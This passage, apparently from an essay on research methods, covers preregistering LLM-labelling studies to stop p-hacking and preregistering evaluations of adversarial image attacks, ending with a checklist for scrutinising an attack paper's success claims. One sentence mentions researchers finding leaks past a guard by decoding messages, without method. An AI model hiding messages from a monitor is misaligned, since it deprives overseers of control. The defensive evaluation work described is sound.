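Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, go further and make researchers wait for a model that doesn't exist yet. When a study uses a language model to label data, a researcher can keep changing the prompt until the labels support the desired conclusion. To prevent this, the researcher registers the prompt, the settings and the kinds of future model that would qualify, then runs the study on the first such model to come out.

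They tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, on the assumption that people had written all of them. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which day was lower in calories. The later day was actually lower in about 50% of the pairs. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. A combination counted as a "hack" if it led a model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or to pick the later day at least 53% of the time.

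| Test | Hacks on one model | Failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| Preregistered test, both tasks | 7 | 6 (86%) |

A model that answered the diary questions by tossing a coin would reach the 53% threshold about 31% of the time, so about 69% of lucky hacks would fail on the next model anyway. The diary result may therefore mostly show that lucky successes usually don't repeat. That is still a good reason to test on a new model, but weak evidence that the prompts exploited quirks of particular models.

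The wait for the next eligible model was short, with a median of 10.3 days. Waiting without registering a plan would not be enough, because four of the six models released after registration still had at least one combination that worked as a hack.

An evaluator could use this protocol for attacks by fixing the ceiling and then attacking the next image model to come out. The best attack settings differ between models, so the evaluator should register the tuning procedure instead of the settings, and repeat that procedure on the new model's pilot images.

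### Objections to fixing the plan

A fixed plan limits how the evaluator counts successes, and it can allow as much tuning as the evaluator's resources allow, so it need not make the test unrealistic even though real attackers don't preregister. A saved adversarial image proves a weakness with or without a plan, so the plan matters only when the evaluator reports how often an attack works or compares two models. A real attacker could still improve the attack after the evaluator freezes it, so the evaluator can keep attacking after the main run and report the additional successes separately.

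Exploration also finds failures that nobody planned to look for. For example, Singh and Srinivasa found three leaks by decoding messages, and their original counts alone would have made the guard look safer than it was. Preregistration allows this kind of work, but Vaccaro asks researchers to label it exploratory and, where it matters, to confirm it in a new registered study.

The objection that someone could finish a study and then register the "plan" is harder to answer, because a timestamp doesn't show what the researchers had already run. Carro and colleagues suggest public registration with outside feedback, because reviewers may ask for changes that a finished study can't accommodate. A researcher could also register many plans privately and publish the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues note that some registries block near-duplicates or eventually make every plan public. A determined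 liar can still get around these safeguards, so the best protection is to test on something the evaluator could not have used earlier, such as a model released after the registration, photographs taken after it, or images that an independent group withholds until the freeze.

A fixed plan can commit the evaluator to a bad choice, as happened with the inherited face-recognition thresholds. The evaluator can correct the choice in a dated amendment, but still has to report the original result, even if it is no longer informative. The correction takes little work if saved images only need rescoring, but more if the attack has to search again within a new ceiling. Testing the LPIPS code on harmless images before registering the plan would catch many such mistakes.

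### Questions for a reader

Suppose an abstract claims: "Our attack fools a defended image classifier with 82% success at LPIPS below 0.15, compared with 61% for the best earlier attack." A reader can check the claim against the paper's methods and data.

1. What is the 82% a percentage of? The authors attacked 300 images that the classifier had labelled correctly. The attack produced 200 images with an LPIPS below 0.15, and 164 of those fooled the classifier. That is 82% of the 200, but only 55% of the 300 eligible images.
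2. Does the result include pilot images? The authors chose the attack settings on the first 50 images, where the attack succeeded 38 times within the ceiling. Without them, it succeeded on 126 of 250, or 50%, with a 95% interval of 44% to 57%.
3. When did the authors choose 0.15, and why? They chose it after the pilot because most of the successful images fell below it, so it may have little to do with what people notice.
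4. How much does the ceiling matter? On the same 250 images, the success rate is 22% at 0.1 and 6% at 0.05. A reader who would have set the ceiling at 0.1 should use the 22%.
5. Which version of LPIPS did they use? They used the standard formula with AlexNet. With Laidlaw and colleagues' square-rooted version, 0.15 would have been a much stricter limit.
6. Did the attack search within the ceiling? It ran without one, and the authors filtered the results afterwards. The classifier could be more vulnerable than the 50% suggests.
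7. Did the earlier attack get the same treatment? The authors tried 40 settings for their own attack and used the default settings for the earlier one. The 61% also leaves out every image above the ceiling. The 21-point lead is therefore not good evidence that the new attack is better.
8. Did anyone look at the altered images? The authors showed them to nobody outside the team, so the paper has no evidence on how visible the changes are.

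A more accurate abstract would say that the attack fooled the classifier on 126 of 250 new images at an LPIPS below 0.15, a ceiling the authors chose after a pilot.
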